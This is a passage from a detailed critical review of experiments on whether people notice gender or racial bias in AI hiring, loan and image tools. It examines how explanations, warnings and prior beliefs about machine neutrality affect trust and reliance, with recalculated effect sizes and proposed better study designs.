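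But making explanations clearer or more faithful has not solved the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, even explanations written by people seemed to make participants accept more wrong answers. Fok and Weld cite research in which models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation improved decisions no more than after-the-fact explanations of complex models did. Explanations worked in the mazes because they let people quickly check the answer, and a clearer or more faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that.

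The defender could also object that paid volunteers doing made-up tasks have little reason to care. The bonus study supports this, since people overrelied less when right answers were worth 50 cents. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Spillner and colleagues, also found that results from simplified tasks did not predict how people performed on real decisions. But more realistic studies have also been disappointing. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that explanations can lead to worse decisions than a recommendation alone.

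The objection also applies to the favourable evidence. Mazes are at least as artificial as guessing strangers' incomes, and they let participants prove on the spot that the AI's path is wrong, which most important decisions don't. A loan officer can prove a model wrong when it counts a debt that a bank statement shows has been repaid, but she can't yet check its prediction about whether the applicant will still have a job next year.

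## Did trust stay stable when a hiring assistant was biased?

Most of these experiments tested ordinary mistakes rather than bias. A hiring assistant that picks a man over an equally qualified woman once may just be breaking a tie, but one that picks the man every time is biased.

In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) gave people a hiring assistant that favoured either men or women. Trust did not differ significantly whichever sex the assistant favoured, or whether or not people saw explanations. Kuhl and Bush suggest that trust may be "more stable than previously assumed", even when an AI is biased. Their experiment could not show this, mainly because nobody in it used an unbiased assistant.

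### Sixty hiring decisions

Participants played a hiring manager at a large company and chose between two applicants 60 times, in three phases of 20 pairs:

1. They chose without help, which gave the researchers a baseline.
2. They chose with recommendations from an AI assistant.
3. They chose without help again.

After each phase, participants rated their confidence in their decisions. At the end, they filled in a trust questionnaire and could answer two open questions, one on whether they had noticed anything about the AI tool and one on the purpose of the study.

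Each applicant had a photo and scores from 2 to 10 for experience, education, references and soft skills. Only the photo, made with an AI image generator, showed whether the applicant was a man or a woman. In each phase, 14 of the 20 pairs were a man and a woman, and the other six were two men or two women.

The assistant was a short set of rules, not a trained model. When both applicants were the same gender, it recommended the one with the higher total score and broke ties at random. When one was a man and the other a woman, it ignored the scores. In two of the four groups it always recommended the man, and in the other two it always recommended the woman.

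One group of each kind also saw a counterfactual explanation with every recommendation, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." For each explanation, the program picked a score that was lower for the rejected applicant than for the recommended one.

| Assistant | Recruited | Analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured women, no explanations | 91 | 73 |
| Favoured men, no explanations | 91 | 69 |
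| Favoured women, explanations | 90 | 70 |
| Favoured men, explanations | 91 | 82 |
| All | 363 | 294 |

Kuhl and Bush removed 69 people to protect the quality of their data. Three took far too long, three failed an attention check, two gave uniform answers in the questionnaire, and nine picked the applicant on the same side more than ten times in a row while working without the AI. The other 52 either agreed or disagreed with both of two statements, one that the assistant could do worse than a novice and one that it could do better, which the researchers considered contradictory.

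This last rule is questionable. Someone who thinks the assistant is about as good as a novice can reasonably disagree with both statements, so the rule may have removed people with a consistent, middling opinion of it. Both statements were also part of the trust questionnaire, so the researchers excluded people based on some of the same answers they used to measure trust. They removed nine people from the group that saw explanations from an assistant favouring men, but 18 to 22 from each of the other groups. That imbalance could be due to chance (p is about .07), but it makes the groups harder to compare.

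Kuhl and Bush call the experiment randomised but also describe recruiting the four groups in stages. If they filled one group before starting the next, the groups may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with the assistant.

### Following the AI without noticing the bias

The AI's recommendations influenced participants' choices. When the two applicants had comparable qualifications, participants followed the recommendation about 70% of the time. If they had ignored it, agreement would have averaged about 50% across the four groups. A general preference for men or women would not have changed that average, because about half of the participants saw an assistant that favoured men and half saw one that favoured women.

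Average agreement ranged from 63% to 75% across groups, and explanations did not significantly change it (F(1,202) = 2.393, p = .123). The 202 degrees of freedom imply that this test covered only 206 people, probably because the others never saw an equally qualified man and woman while they had the AI's help.

Only eight of the 294 participants mentioned any systematic bias, though the assistant had favoured the same gender in all 14 mixed pairs. A fair assistant that picked the man half the time would produce such a one-sided run only about once in 8,000 attempts. Participants could see the run only if they sorted the recommendations by gender, and those who looked for a pattern mostly considered other factors. Fifty-one tried to work out the assistant's method and guessed, for example, that it gave the most weight to education or favoured the applicant on the left. Eight may be an undercount,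 because the question was optional and didn't mention bias.

### How much could trust have differed?

The trust questionnaire was a version of the scale by Hoffman and colleagues. Nine statements, each rated from 1 to 5, counted towards the total, so scores could range from 9 to 45. Kuhl and Bush had predicted that explanations would raise trust.

They report F statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the variation among people within each group. Together with the group sizes, these give the approximate difference in standard deviations:

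d ≈ √F × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

142 people got no explanations and 152 got them, so d ≈ √0.768 × √(1/142 + 1/152) ≈ 0.10. An F statistic doesn't show which group scored higher, so the plus and minus signs in the table only distinguish one direction from the other.

| What the test compares | F(1,290) | p | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with no explanations | 0.768 | .382 | 0.10 | −0.13 to 0.33 |
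| Favouring men with favouring women | 0.003 | .959 | 0.01 | −0.22 to 0.24 |
| The effect of explanations when the AI favoured men with their effect when it favoured women | 3.253 | .072 | 0.42 | −0.04 to 0.88 |

The first two rows come fairly close to showing equivalence. The test described earlier rules out a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in average trust with and without explanations, but not a difference of 0.2. For the direction of the bias, it narrowly rules out a difference of 0.2. The data on explanations also rule out an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the average in Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis.

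The third row is less reassuring, because matching averages can hide opposite effects. At face value, explanations changed trust by about 0.31 standard deviations in one direction for one kind of bias, and by about 0.11 in the other direction for the other kind. This pattern could easily be due to chance, but the larger effect could also be anything from about zero to 0.64.

Kuhl and Bush chose their sample size to detect small effects, but they based it on measuring each person three times, and they measured trust only once. With 294 people, they had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of explanations only if it was at least 0.33 standard deviations, and they would have needed an even larger difference to detect the pattern in the third row.

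### Equal trust in equally biased assistants

Even equal trust in the two groups would not show that people ignore bias. The two assistants were equally biased, one in favour of men and the other in favour of women. If every participant had noticed the bias and lost trust because of it, trust could have fallen by the same amount in both groups, leaving their scores as equal as if nobody had noticed.

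Kuhl and Bush changed which gender the assistant treated unfairly, but not how unfair it was, and they had no unbiased assistant for comparison. They therefore did not run Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust.

Other researchers have included a fair system. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job applicants with a racially biased AI, a neutral one and no AI, but focused on people's choices rather than their trust. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues asked 40 people to compare explanations from a fair face-recognition model and two biased ones.

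Kuhl and Bush asked about trust only after the third phase, when people had already made 20 more decisions without the AI, so they also could not show whether it was stable over time. Trust might have risen as people got used to the assistant, or fallen and then recovered. They did ask about confidence after each phase, and found that how it changed depended on which gender the AI favoured (p = .015), but they could not check for a similar pattern in trust.

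The questionnaire was also poorly suited to detecting a reaction to bias. None of its statements was about fairness, and the comparison with a novice counted twice because it appeared in two wordings. Someone who found the assistant sexist but quick and predictable could still have given it a high score. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, trusting the assistant to pick good applicants and trusting it not to discriminate involve different contracts.

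The assistant's ordinary mistakes also make the trust scores harder to interpret. Kuhl and Bush wanted the two applicants in each pair to have similar totals. The average difference was close to zero, but the differences had a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly what random pairing would produce. Because the program ignored the applicants' scores in mixed-gender pairs, it must have recommended the one with the lower total in nearly half of them. Some participants called the assistant "illogical" or "confusing", and they may have been reacting to these mistakes without connecting them to gender. If people had trusted this assistant less than a fair and accurate one, its errors might have been the reason rather than its bias.

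### Explanations that gave a false reason

When the assistant chose between a man and a woman, the program used only gender, so a better education score would not have changed its recommendation. A faithful counterfactual from the assistant that favoured men would have been that it would have recommended candidate B if B had been a man. The explanations participants saw were therefore false for the 14 mixed-gender pairs out of 20. They could be true for the six same-gender pairs, because a high enough education score would have given the rejected applicant the higher total.

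Participants saw the same kind of explanation, and it looked just as sensible, whether or not the recommendation was biased. By Bayes' rule, the explanations therefore couldn't help them tell when gender had decided the recommendation. A very attentive reader might have wondered why the assistant rejected one woman because of her education and another, who had the higher total, because of her soft skills. That would have suggested that the assistant was inconsistent, but not that it was using gender.

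Kuhl and Bush conclude that current explanations may not be enough to help people find patterns of bias, because few participants detected it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, since the explanations left out the one fact that would have exposed the bias. It is better evidence on whether false but plausible reasons make people trust a biased assistant more. On average, these reasons had little effect on trust.

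Real explanations can also leave out the characteristic that matters. A model that isn't given an applicant's gender can still disadvantage women through something related to gender, such as a gap in employment. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, 2023) found that explanations helped people detect direct bias but not this indirect kind. The hiring assistant, by contrast, used gender directly, and its explanations hid this.

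### Why did later choices turn against the AI's preference?

Kuhl and Bush compared how often participants chose a man over a woman with the same total score, before working with the AI and after it was gone. People who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted away from it. The difference between these shifts was significant (F(1,126) = 9.343, p = .003).

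The shift without explanations fits earlier findings. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify tissue samples as healthy or diseased, and randomly assigned some participants to get help from an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. In the second experiment, people who had used this AI later misclassified 18% of those samples when working without it, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also reports that people who interact repeatedly with biased AI become more biased.

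Kuhl and Bush suggest that explanations reversed this shift through reactance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* explains that people experience reactance when they sense a threat to their freedom, which motivates them to restore it. On this account, the explanations made participants vaguely aware of the AI's preference, and the participants overcompensated once they could choose alone.

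Few people mentioned the bias, but this doesn't rule out reactance, because people may try to restore their freedom without being aware of their reactance, according to *Analysis and Psychoeducational Implications of the Behavior Factor During the COVID-19 Emergency*. But reactance usually comes with anger and a negative view of the source of the threat, according to *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps*. If explanations had caused reactance, people who saw them should have trusted the assistant less or followed it less often, and the experiment found no significant sign of either. It is also unclear why a sentence about education would feel more threatening than a recommendation alone.

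Direct warnings seem to have a milder effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that telling participants the AI could be wrong reduced the carry-over of its bias. In the third experiment, however, people who had used the AI still made more errors than people who had worked alone. The first experiment also included ambiguous samples with no right answer, which participants could have tended to classify against the AI's bias. Participants told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong classified 45% of these samples in line with its bias, compared with 54% for those told nothing about its accuracy. The three groups did not differ significantly on this measure. It would be odd if a false reason that never mentioned bias had a stronger effect than an explicit warning, although the tasks were very different.

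A simpler possibility is that the explanations drew attention to the four scores. Someone who has read 20 sentences about education, references and soft skills may look harder at these scores afterwards and less at the photos. This would stop the AI's bias from carrying over, but not reverse it.

The significant result shows that bias carried over differently with and without explanations, but not that both shifts were real. The published statistics imply that one shift was about 0.7 standard deviations and would have been significant by itself (p < .01), while the other was about 0.4 and would not (p ≈ .13). They don't show which was which. If the shift without explanations was the larger one, explanations may simply have prevented the carry-over, and the apparent reversal may be noise.

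The results could be very noisy. Only 130 of the 294 participants saw an equally scored man and woman both before and after working with the AI. Because total scores varied widely, only about one in 12 pairs of a man and a woman would have had equal scores, so most of these 130 people probably made just one or two relevant decisions in each phase. Someone who had one such pair in each phase, and chose the woman the first time and the man the second, would count as having moved all the way from favouring women to favouring men.

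The explanations might also have made participants sympathise with the rejected applicants. Each one described how a single better score would have got the rejected applicant chosen, and when a man and a woman were compared, the rejected applicant was the same gender every time. Participants who kept reading that women had narrowly missed out might have started to favour women without reacting against the AI. Kuhl and Bush did not measure feelings of pressure, attention or sympathy, so they can't tell these accounts apart, and they acknowledge that they did not explore how the explanations changed people's choices.

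### Testing whether trust responds to bias

After 20 recommendations from a gender-biased hiring assistant, people's average trust was similar whether or not they had seen explanations that gave a false reason, and whether the assistant favoured men or women. This finding is narrower than the suggestion that trust is stable under bias.

To test the broader claim, researchers would have to assign people at random to a fair assistant or a biased one. Both should recommend the weaker applicant equally often, so that they differ only in who suffers from the mistakes. The fair assistant might give education too much weight, for example, while its mistakes fell equally on men and women. Five groups would be enough:

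| Assistant | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Fair | None |
| Fair | Faithful, naming the qualification that decided |
| Biased | None |
| Biased | False, naming a qualification |
| Biased | Faithful, naming gender when it decided |

The researchers should ask about trust before the first recommendation and right after the last, with separate questions about competence and fairness. They should also include a fixed number of equally qualified mixed pairs in every phase, so that the measure of people's own bias doesn't depend on one or two decisions.

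If people trusted the biased and fair assistants equally when neither gave explanations, their trust would be insensitive to the bias. To have an 80% chance of showing that trust differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 430 people in each of those two groups, assuming there was truly no difference. If faithful explanations then lowered trust in the biased assistant but not in the fair one, they would have helped people match their trust to what each assistant deserved.

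## Do people notice a biased system, and do they stop following it?

Kuhl and Bush did not compare their biased assistants with a fair one. Other researchers have made that comparison, either by giving some participants a fair system or by making a fair system biased partway through. In all but one of these experiments, participants got no explanations, so they had to detect the bias from the system's training data or its output.

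People may notice that a system is biased without trusting it less or following it less. A loan officer might notice that her model rejects women more often than men but trust it as much as before, because she assumes the women's finances are worse.

### Noticing

A system that learns from skewed examples can become biased, so people might be able to spot the problem early by looking at the examples. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 769 people. Participants saw a prototype that supposedly read emotions from faces, along with some of the pictures used to train it. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. The second used pictures that left out a race, for example by showing only white faces. The third, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, used both kinds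 of skew, the reverse of each, and a set of pictures in which race and emotion were unrelated.

In Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, researchers asked participants whether an AI system treated every racial group equally, and most noticed no bias. They generally became suspicious only when they saw biased results, such as the system reading white faces correctly and Black faces incorrectly. Black participants were more likely than white participants to see bias in the training pictures, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

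Sundar concludes that people failed to see the link between race and emotion in the pictures. A question about equal treatment can't establish that, because some participants may have noticed that all the happy faces were white without realising what a system might learn from them. Pointing out the pattern would help people who had missed it, but these participants would need to know why it matters.

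Results are easier to interpret than training data, but a few results may still be weak evidence of bias. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a similar emotion reader. Some saw it classify two white faces correctly and two Black faces wrongly, while others saw it get all four right. The first group rated its racial bias at 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.70 for the second. People clearly noticed the difference, but the higher rating is only about the midpoint of the scale. Such caution is reasonable, because a fair system that got two of these four faces wrong at random would get both Black faces wrong one time in six.

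Kares, König and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, gave people stronger evidence. In the first of their two experiments, participants learned that 52 men and 51 women had applied for a job, and saw a preselection of 12 of them. For some participants, ten of the 12 were men. Only about one in 65 random draws from these applicants would include ten or more men. The researchers asked whether the preselection had more men, more women or equal numbers, and 91% of the participants shown ten men and two women knew that it was unequal.

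By contrast, very few of Kuhl and Bush's participants mentioned bias. They saw the assistant's recommendations one pair at a time, and the final question didn't mention gender. Kares and colleagues' participants saw all 12 applicants together, and the question they were asked specified what to count. A loan officer usually doesn't have the advantage of seeing applicants together or being told what to count.

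### When trust falls

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Langer, König and colleagues (2022) measured people's trust in an adviser before and after its advice became biased. Their 121 German participants, most of them psychology students, played a hiring manager in 12 rounds. In each round, either a human colleague or an automated system preselected six to eight applicants. Participants rated the adviser and then accepted or rejected the preselection. They knew that diversity was one of the company's three goals.

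In rounds five to eight, the preselections were mostly men. Before round nine, participants received an apology for the imbalance and were told that the problem had been solved. They had almost certainly noticed the imbalance themselves. In every round they had to rate how fair the preselection was and whether it served the goal of diversity, and both ratings fell in the biased rounds.

Trust fell for both the colleague and the automated system, but significantly less for the system. This may be partly because people trusted the system less from the start, so their trust had less room to fall. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants initially rated the two as about equally trustworthy on a combined measure of ability, integrity and benevolence, and the colleague's rating then dropped below the system's.

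The gap did not appear in what people did. The table shows how often they accepted the preselection.

| Adviser | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–8 (mostly men) | Rounds 9–12 (after the apology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Automated system | 69% | 28% | 69% |

People's decisions suggest that they were as unwilling to accept biased work from a machine as from a colleague, although their questionnaire answers alone would suggest more leniency towards the machine. However, rejecting the work had no downside for them, whereas a real manager might have to find new candidates herself.

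In two experiments by Kares and colleagues, people trusted an automated system less than a human, but a mostly male shortlist did not lower trust in one significantly more than in the other. The first experiment was about hiring and the second about choosing employees for a bonus. Each participant saw a single shortlist made by a human, an automated system or the two together. On a five-point scale, a mostly male shortlist lowered trust in the human by 0.46 points in the first experiment and 0.55 in the second. The published estimates imply falls of 0.26 and 0.42 for the automated system.

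These falls are smaller for the system, as in Langer and colleagues' experiment, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also be large, since the 95% confidence interval in the hiring experiment runs from a fall 0.44 points larger for the system to one 0.85 points smaller. The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

People also rejected the lopsided preselections more often than the balanced ones. In the bonus experiment, they rejected 38% of the lopsided preselections and 12% of the balanced ones, as calculated from the published percentages. The difference in the hiring experiment was smaller and not statistically significant.

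People who see an unfair result don't always conclude that the adviser is biased. In the hiring experiment, participants thought the mostly male preselection was less fair than the balanced one. But those who believed a human had made the preselection did not rate that person as more biased when it was mostly male than when it was balanced. They may have attributed the imbalance to the applicant pool or to chance.

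In Chen and Sundar's experiment, participants trusted the system much less when its results were visibly biased. Before seeing any results, they looked at a sample of training pictures whose labels were either all correct or half wrong. Among people who found the training data moderately credible, trust in the system's competence averaged 3.62 out of 7 after biased results and 5.37 after flawless ones. Credible training data greatly increased trust in the system's competence when people saw no results, but made almost no difference when the results were biased.

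However, the biased system was right about only two of the four faces, while the unbiased one was right about all four. People may have lost trust in the biased system because it made mistakes, regardless of the race of the people it got wrong. To tell whether people were reacting to the bias or just to the mistakes, the researchers would have needed a third system that got one white face and one Black face wrong.

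Accurate labels also made people more willing to follow the system's advice, even after they had seen it fail on both Black faces. Chen and Sundar call this willingness "behavioral trust", but they measured it with a questionnaire, so it is closer to self-reported trust than to reliance.

In *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested bias without adding ordinary mistakes. They asked 437 American adults to choose two occupations from a list that included surgeon, engineer and lawyer, and to request four pictures of each from a mock AI tool. Some participants got eight men, while others got four men and four women. A picture of a male surgeon isn't a mistake, so the all-male set was biased only as a whole.

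Seeing only men lowered trust among people who thought that others approved of using AI, provided they hadn't just read an essay about gender bias in AI. The researchers had expected social approval to weaken the effect and the essay to strengthen it, but found the opposite. They also measured participants' views about social approval instead of assigning them, so this result is tentative. Still, this is the closest of these experiments to the comparison that Kuhl and Bush lacked, and it suggests that bias alone lowers trust in some circumstances but not others.

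*The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI* is the exception that did include explanations. It describes an online experiment with a mock job recommender called JobMatcher. The researchers built violations of trust into a job match and varied how they explained them. The explanations had little effect on people's trust in the algorithm or their understanding of the match. This is weak evidence that people don't mind such violations, because explanations that don't improve understanding are unlikely to change trust.

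### Following biased advice

Langer and colleagues' participants could reject a whole list whose imbalance was obvious. Wilson and colleagues instead asked 528 people to choose individuals. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. All five applicants were men. Four had similarly good work histories, and of these, two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships, such as in an Asian Student Union, indicated the applicants' race. Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose either both white men and one of the other two, or one white man and both of the others.

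Each participant did this once without AI and then three times with recommendations from a simulated AI. One set of recommendations was unbiased, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked résumés, and reversed its direction for some participants. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often participants chose mostly white applicants.

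| Recommendations | Share favouring white applicants | People's choices, high-status jobs | People's choices, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Even | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white applicants | About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias for white applicants | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% | 14% |

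People's choices moved towards whichever group the AI favoured, and a more severe bias didn't seem to make people more resistant. Their choices were close to those of someone who follows the AI nine times out of ten, however biased it is. Such a person would choose mostly white applicants 70% of the time under a moderate bias towards white applicants and 90% of the time under a severe one.

Participants had little reason to suspect bias, though. Each saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, and a fair AI that picked two of the four qualified applicants at random would pick both white men one time in six. Following the AI also didn't require them to choose less qualified applicants. The experiment is strong evidence that biased advice changes decisions between similar applicants, but it doesn't show that people would follow such advice against clear evidence.

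A low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its bias. When the AI recommended only non-white applicants for high-status jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to pick mostly white applicants than when they had no AI. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4 points on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise familiar biases more easily. However, this analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions only after making their choices.

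Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, which indicates how closely they associate race with social status. Employers sometimes use such tests in unconscious bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first made people about 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype.

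The evidence that the test helps people resist a biased AI is weaker than it sounds. The order of the tasks changed the effect of job status on people's choices (p = .006), but none of the follow-up comparisons between individual groups was significant. The significant result also didn't depend on what the AI had recommended, so the test may have changed which applicants people preferred without making them any better at resisting the AI's bias.

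Noticing the bias may help more. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on hiring advice when they noticed that it was biased. But the people who noticed the bias may have been warier of AI from the start.

People sometimes keep following a system even after noticing that it makes mistakes. The AI in Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments was always wrong about one type of tissue sample. This was a systematic error, not a bias against a group of people. Participants could easily see it because they only had to judge which of two colours was more common.

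In the third experiment, 99 people first sorted samples alone and got 7% of this type wrong. They then got 37% wrong with the AI's advice. About 81% of them said they had detected mistakes in the advice. Even if the other 19% had followed every wrong recommendation, they would account for only about half of the errors people made with the advice. Some people must therefore have followed wrong advice even though they realised, at least by the end, that the AI made mistakes.

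Another 98 people did the two tasks in the opposite order. They got 37% of these samples wrong with the AI and 33% wrong after it was gone. When they sorted new samples with equal amounts of both colours, they chose the answer that matched the AI's error 3.7 times out of five, compared with 2.7 times for people who hadn't used the AI yet. They may have learned the AI's rule or got out of the habit of looking closely.

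People can also judge a system's overall accuracy well and still follow its systematic mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), the AI was wrong 17% of the time. Participants who had no information about its accuracy estimated 22%, which was closer than the estimates of those who did. Yet with the AI's help, they got 29% of the samples in its blind spot wrong, compared with 13% for participants who had read that a fifth of its recommendations were wrong. The difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the task with AI.

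### Do people assume that machines are neutral?

Sundar told Penn State that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't". If so, they might excuse signs of bias in a machine that they would not excuse in a person.

There is fairly good evidence that people hold this belief. At the start of Langer and colleagues' experiment, participants thought the automated system was less able than the human colleague, but more objective and less biased. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people who received an unfavourable decision considered it fairer if it came from an AI than from a human.

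It is less clear that the belief protects trust when bias appears. In Langer and colleagues' experiment, ratings of objectivity and lack of bias fell less for the system than for the human colleague, which fits the idea. But people may also react more strongly to a biased colleague because a person can discriminate on purpose. Research by Bigman and colleagues, cited by Langer and colleagues, suggests that algorithmic discrimination causes less outrage than human discrimination. Someone might recognise that a system is biased and still react mildly because nobody seems to have intended the bias.

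In Kares and colleagues' hiring experiment, among people who saw a balanced preselection, the automated system scored 0.45 points higher than the human for being unbiased, on a five-point scale. This difference was just short of statistical significance. Among people who saw a preselection of mostly men, the gap was only about 0.1. The belief that the system was less biased than the human may have weakened once people saw evidence against it, but the change in the gap could also be due to chance.

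A better test of whether the belief matters is to change it, as Langer and colleagues did by telling half their participants that the adviser could make errors. This made trust in the automated system fall further when the bias appeared, as one would expect if people had been relying on the system to be consistent. But when the researchers put back most of the 90 people they had excluded from the original 211, the effect was mostly no longer statistically significant. The warning was also about errors in general, not bias.

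People who read Guo and colleagues' essay warning about gender bias in AI did not trust the image generator significantly less after seeing only men. This seems to count against the idea that people are slower to hold bias against a machine when they assume it is neutral. However, the essay may have lowered their trust before they saw any pictures, or the pictures may only have confirmed what they had just read.

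*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) reports an experiment with 597 people. Those who saw signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who had labelled it, expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more. This supports the idea that people trust a system more if they expect it to be fair, but diverse data may also have made the system seem more competent.

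So the belief probably raises trust before people have seen much of a system's output, but nobody has shown that it keeps trust high once they have seen clear bias. The standard they compare the output with may matter more. Langer and colleagues' participants knew that the company wanted diversity, and Kares and colleagues' participants knew that about half the applicants were women, so a list of mostly men clearly fell short. Guo and colleagues' participants had no such standard for pictures of surgeons, and some may have thought that eight men looked normal. A loan officer who sees one file at a time, and doesn't know how many women would have repaid their loans, has even less to compare her model's recommendations with.

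## When do explanations reveal bias, and when do they hide it?

Most people in those experiments had to infer bias from a system's results or its training data. An explanation could make bias much easier to detect. If the loan officer's screen listed "sex: female, minus 9" among the reasons for a refusal, she could suspect that the model treats women worse without comparing hundreds of files.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, how a loan model reached its recommendations. Their paper, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, provides the best evidence that trust responds to explanations like these.

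### Understanding a sexist loan model

The model used each applicant's age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. In a test set, it approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Participants saw seven scenarios, each with a recommendation and a chart explaining it. Three were about men, three were about women, and the seventh compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex. The model approved one of them and refused the other.

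After each scenario, participants answered questions that tested how well they understood the model. They also rated how much they trusted it and how fair they thought it was. In the first part of the research, 438 people each saw one of six displays, all based on popular explanation tools. The table shows the average total scores. Each column has its own scale.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
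|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart and table (LIME) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| Stacked arrows (SHAP waterfall) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| Single divided bar (SHAP force) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| Coloured table (ELI5) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Separate graph for each fact (ceteris-paribus profiles) | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| If-then rules with examples (Anchors) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The first four displays showed directly how much each fact counted for or against the applicant. With the other two, people had to work this out, and they understood the model less, saw less bias in it and trusted it more.

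People with higher comprehension tended to report less trust (r = −0.28), and differences in comprehension accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust. Perceived bias seems to explain this link, because comprehension had no significant relationship with trust once Kaufman and colleagues accounted for perceived bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension.

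This analysis can't establish that seeing bias caused the distrust, because someone who already distrusted the model might be quicker to call it unfair. The bias and trust questions also overlap. The bias score included whether the model used unnecessary information, and the trust questions included whether it was accurate. Someone who thinks the model uses unnecessary information will probably also doubt its accuracy.

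### Changing the chart and changing the model

Three further experiments tested cause and effect more directly. The first added exact values to the separate graphs, which people had found hard to understand. The values appeared when people moved the mouse over the graphs. The second replaced the biased model with one trained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. This model was slightly less accurate (79.0% compared with 81.4%).

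The third experiment compared two charts of the same biased model. One was as simple as possible, and the other added the kinds of graphs that had been associated with low perceived bias in the first part of the research. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values added | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
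| Busier chart, same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

People trusted the fairer model more, as they should. But the busier chart also raised trust, even though the model was just as biased and people understood the chart almost as well as the simpler one. If this result holds up, a supplier could make people trust a biased model more by cluttering its charts.

The statistical evidence for the charts is weaker than it looks. With about 75 people per group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations would normally have a p-value of about .2. Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below .001 for all three effects on trust, probably because they treated each person's ratings of different scenarios as if they came from different people. In a rough recalculation with one score per person, only the effect of the fairer model is still significant (p ≈ .01). The first experiment also reused a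 group from the earlier surveys for comparison, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions of the graphs.

The second experiment passes the main part of Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust, because trust changed when the researchers changed how fair the model was. However, no group in Kaufman and colleagues' research saw only the recommendations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed. The scenario with the matched man and woman could have exposed the bias by itself, because anyone could see that two otherwise identical applicants got different answers.

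Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when people thought the model would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one, than when they thought neither. They also saw much less bias in these cases. The fairer model's effect on trust was about a third as large.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the outcome, though, because the researchers didn't control what people expected the model to decide, and saying that the model would be right to refuse you already expresses trust in it. Still, the comparison suggests that people who benefit from a biased model may be the least likely to object to it.

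### When the explanation doesn't mention sex

All six displays could list sex as a reason for the recommendation. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that seeing it may have prompted people to think of discrimination. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants considered the model discriminatory, whichever version they saw.

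An explanation of a bank's model is unlikely to reveal bias this way. US law forbids lenders to base loan decisions on gender, as Goyal and colleagues note, so a lawful model wouldn't have gender as an input and a faithful explanation couldn't list it. But the model might use a proxy, a fact closely associated with gender.

Goyal and colleagues asked 350 people to predict whether borrowers on Prosper, a US lending website, would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers assigned each borrower a gender so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. For some participants, the model used gender directly. For others, it used a college the researchers had assigned to each borrower, and women's colleges such as Bryn Mawr counted against the borrower.

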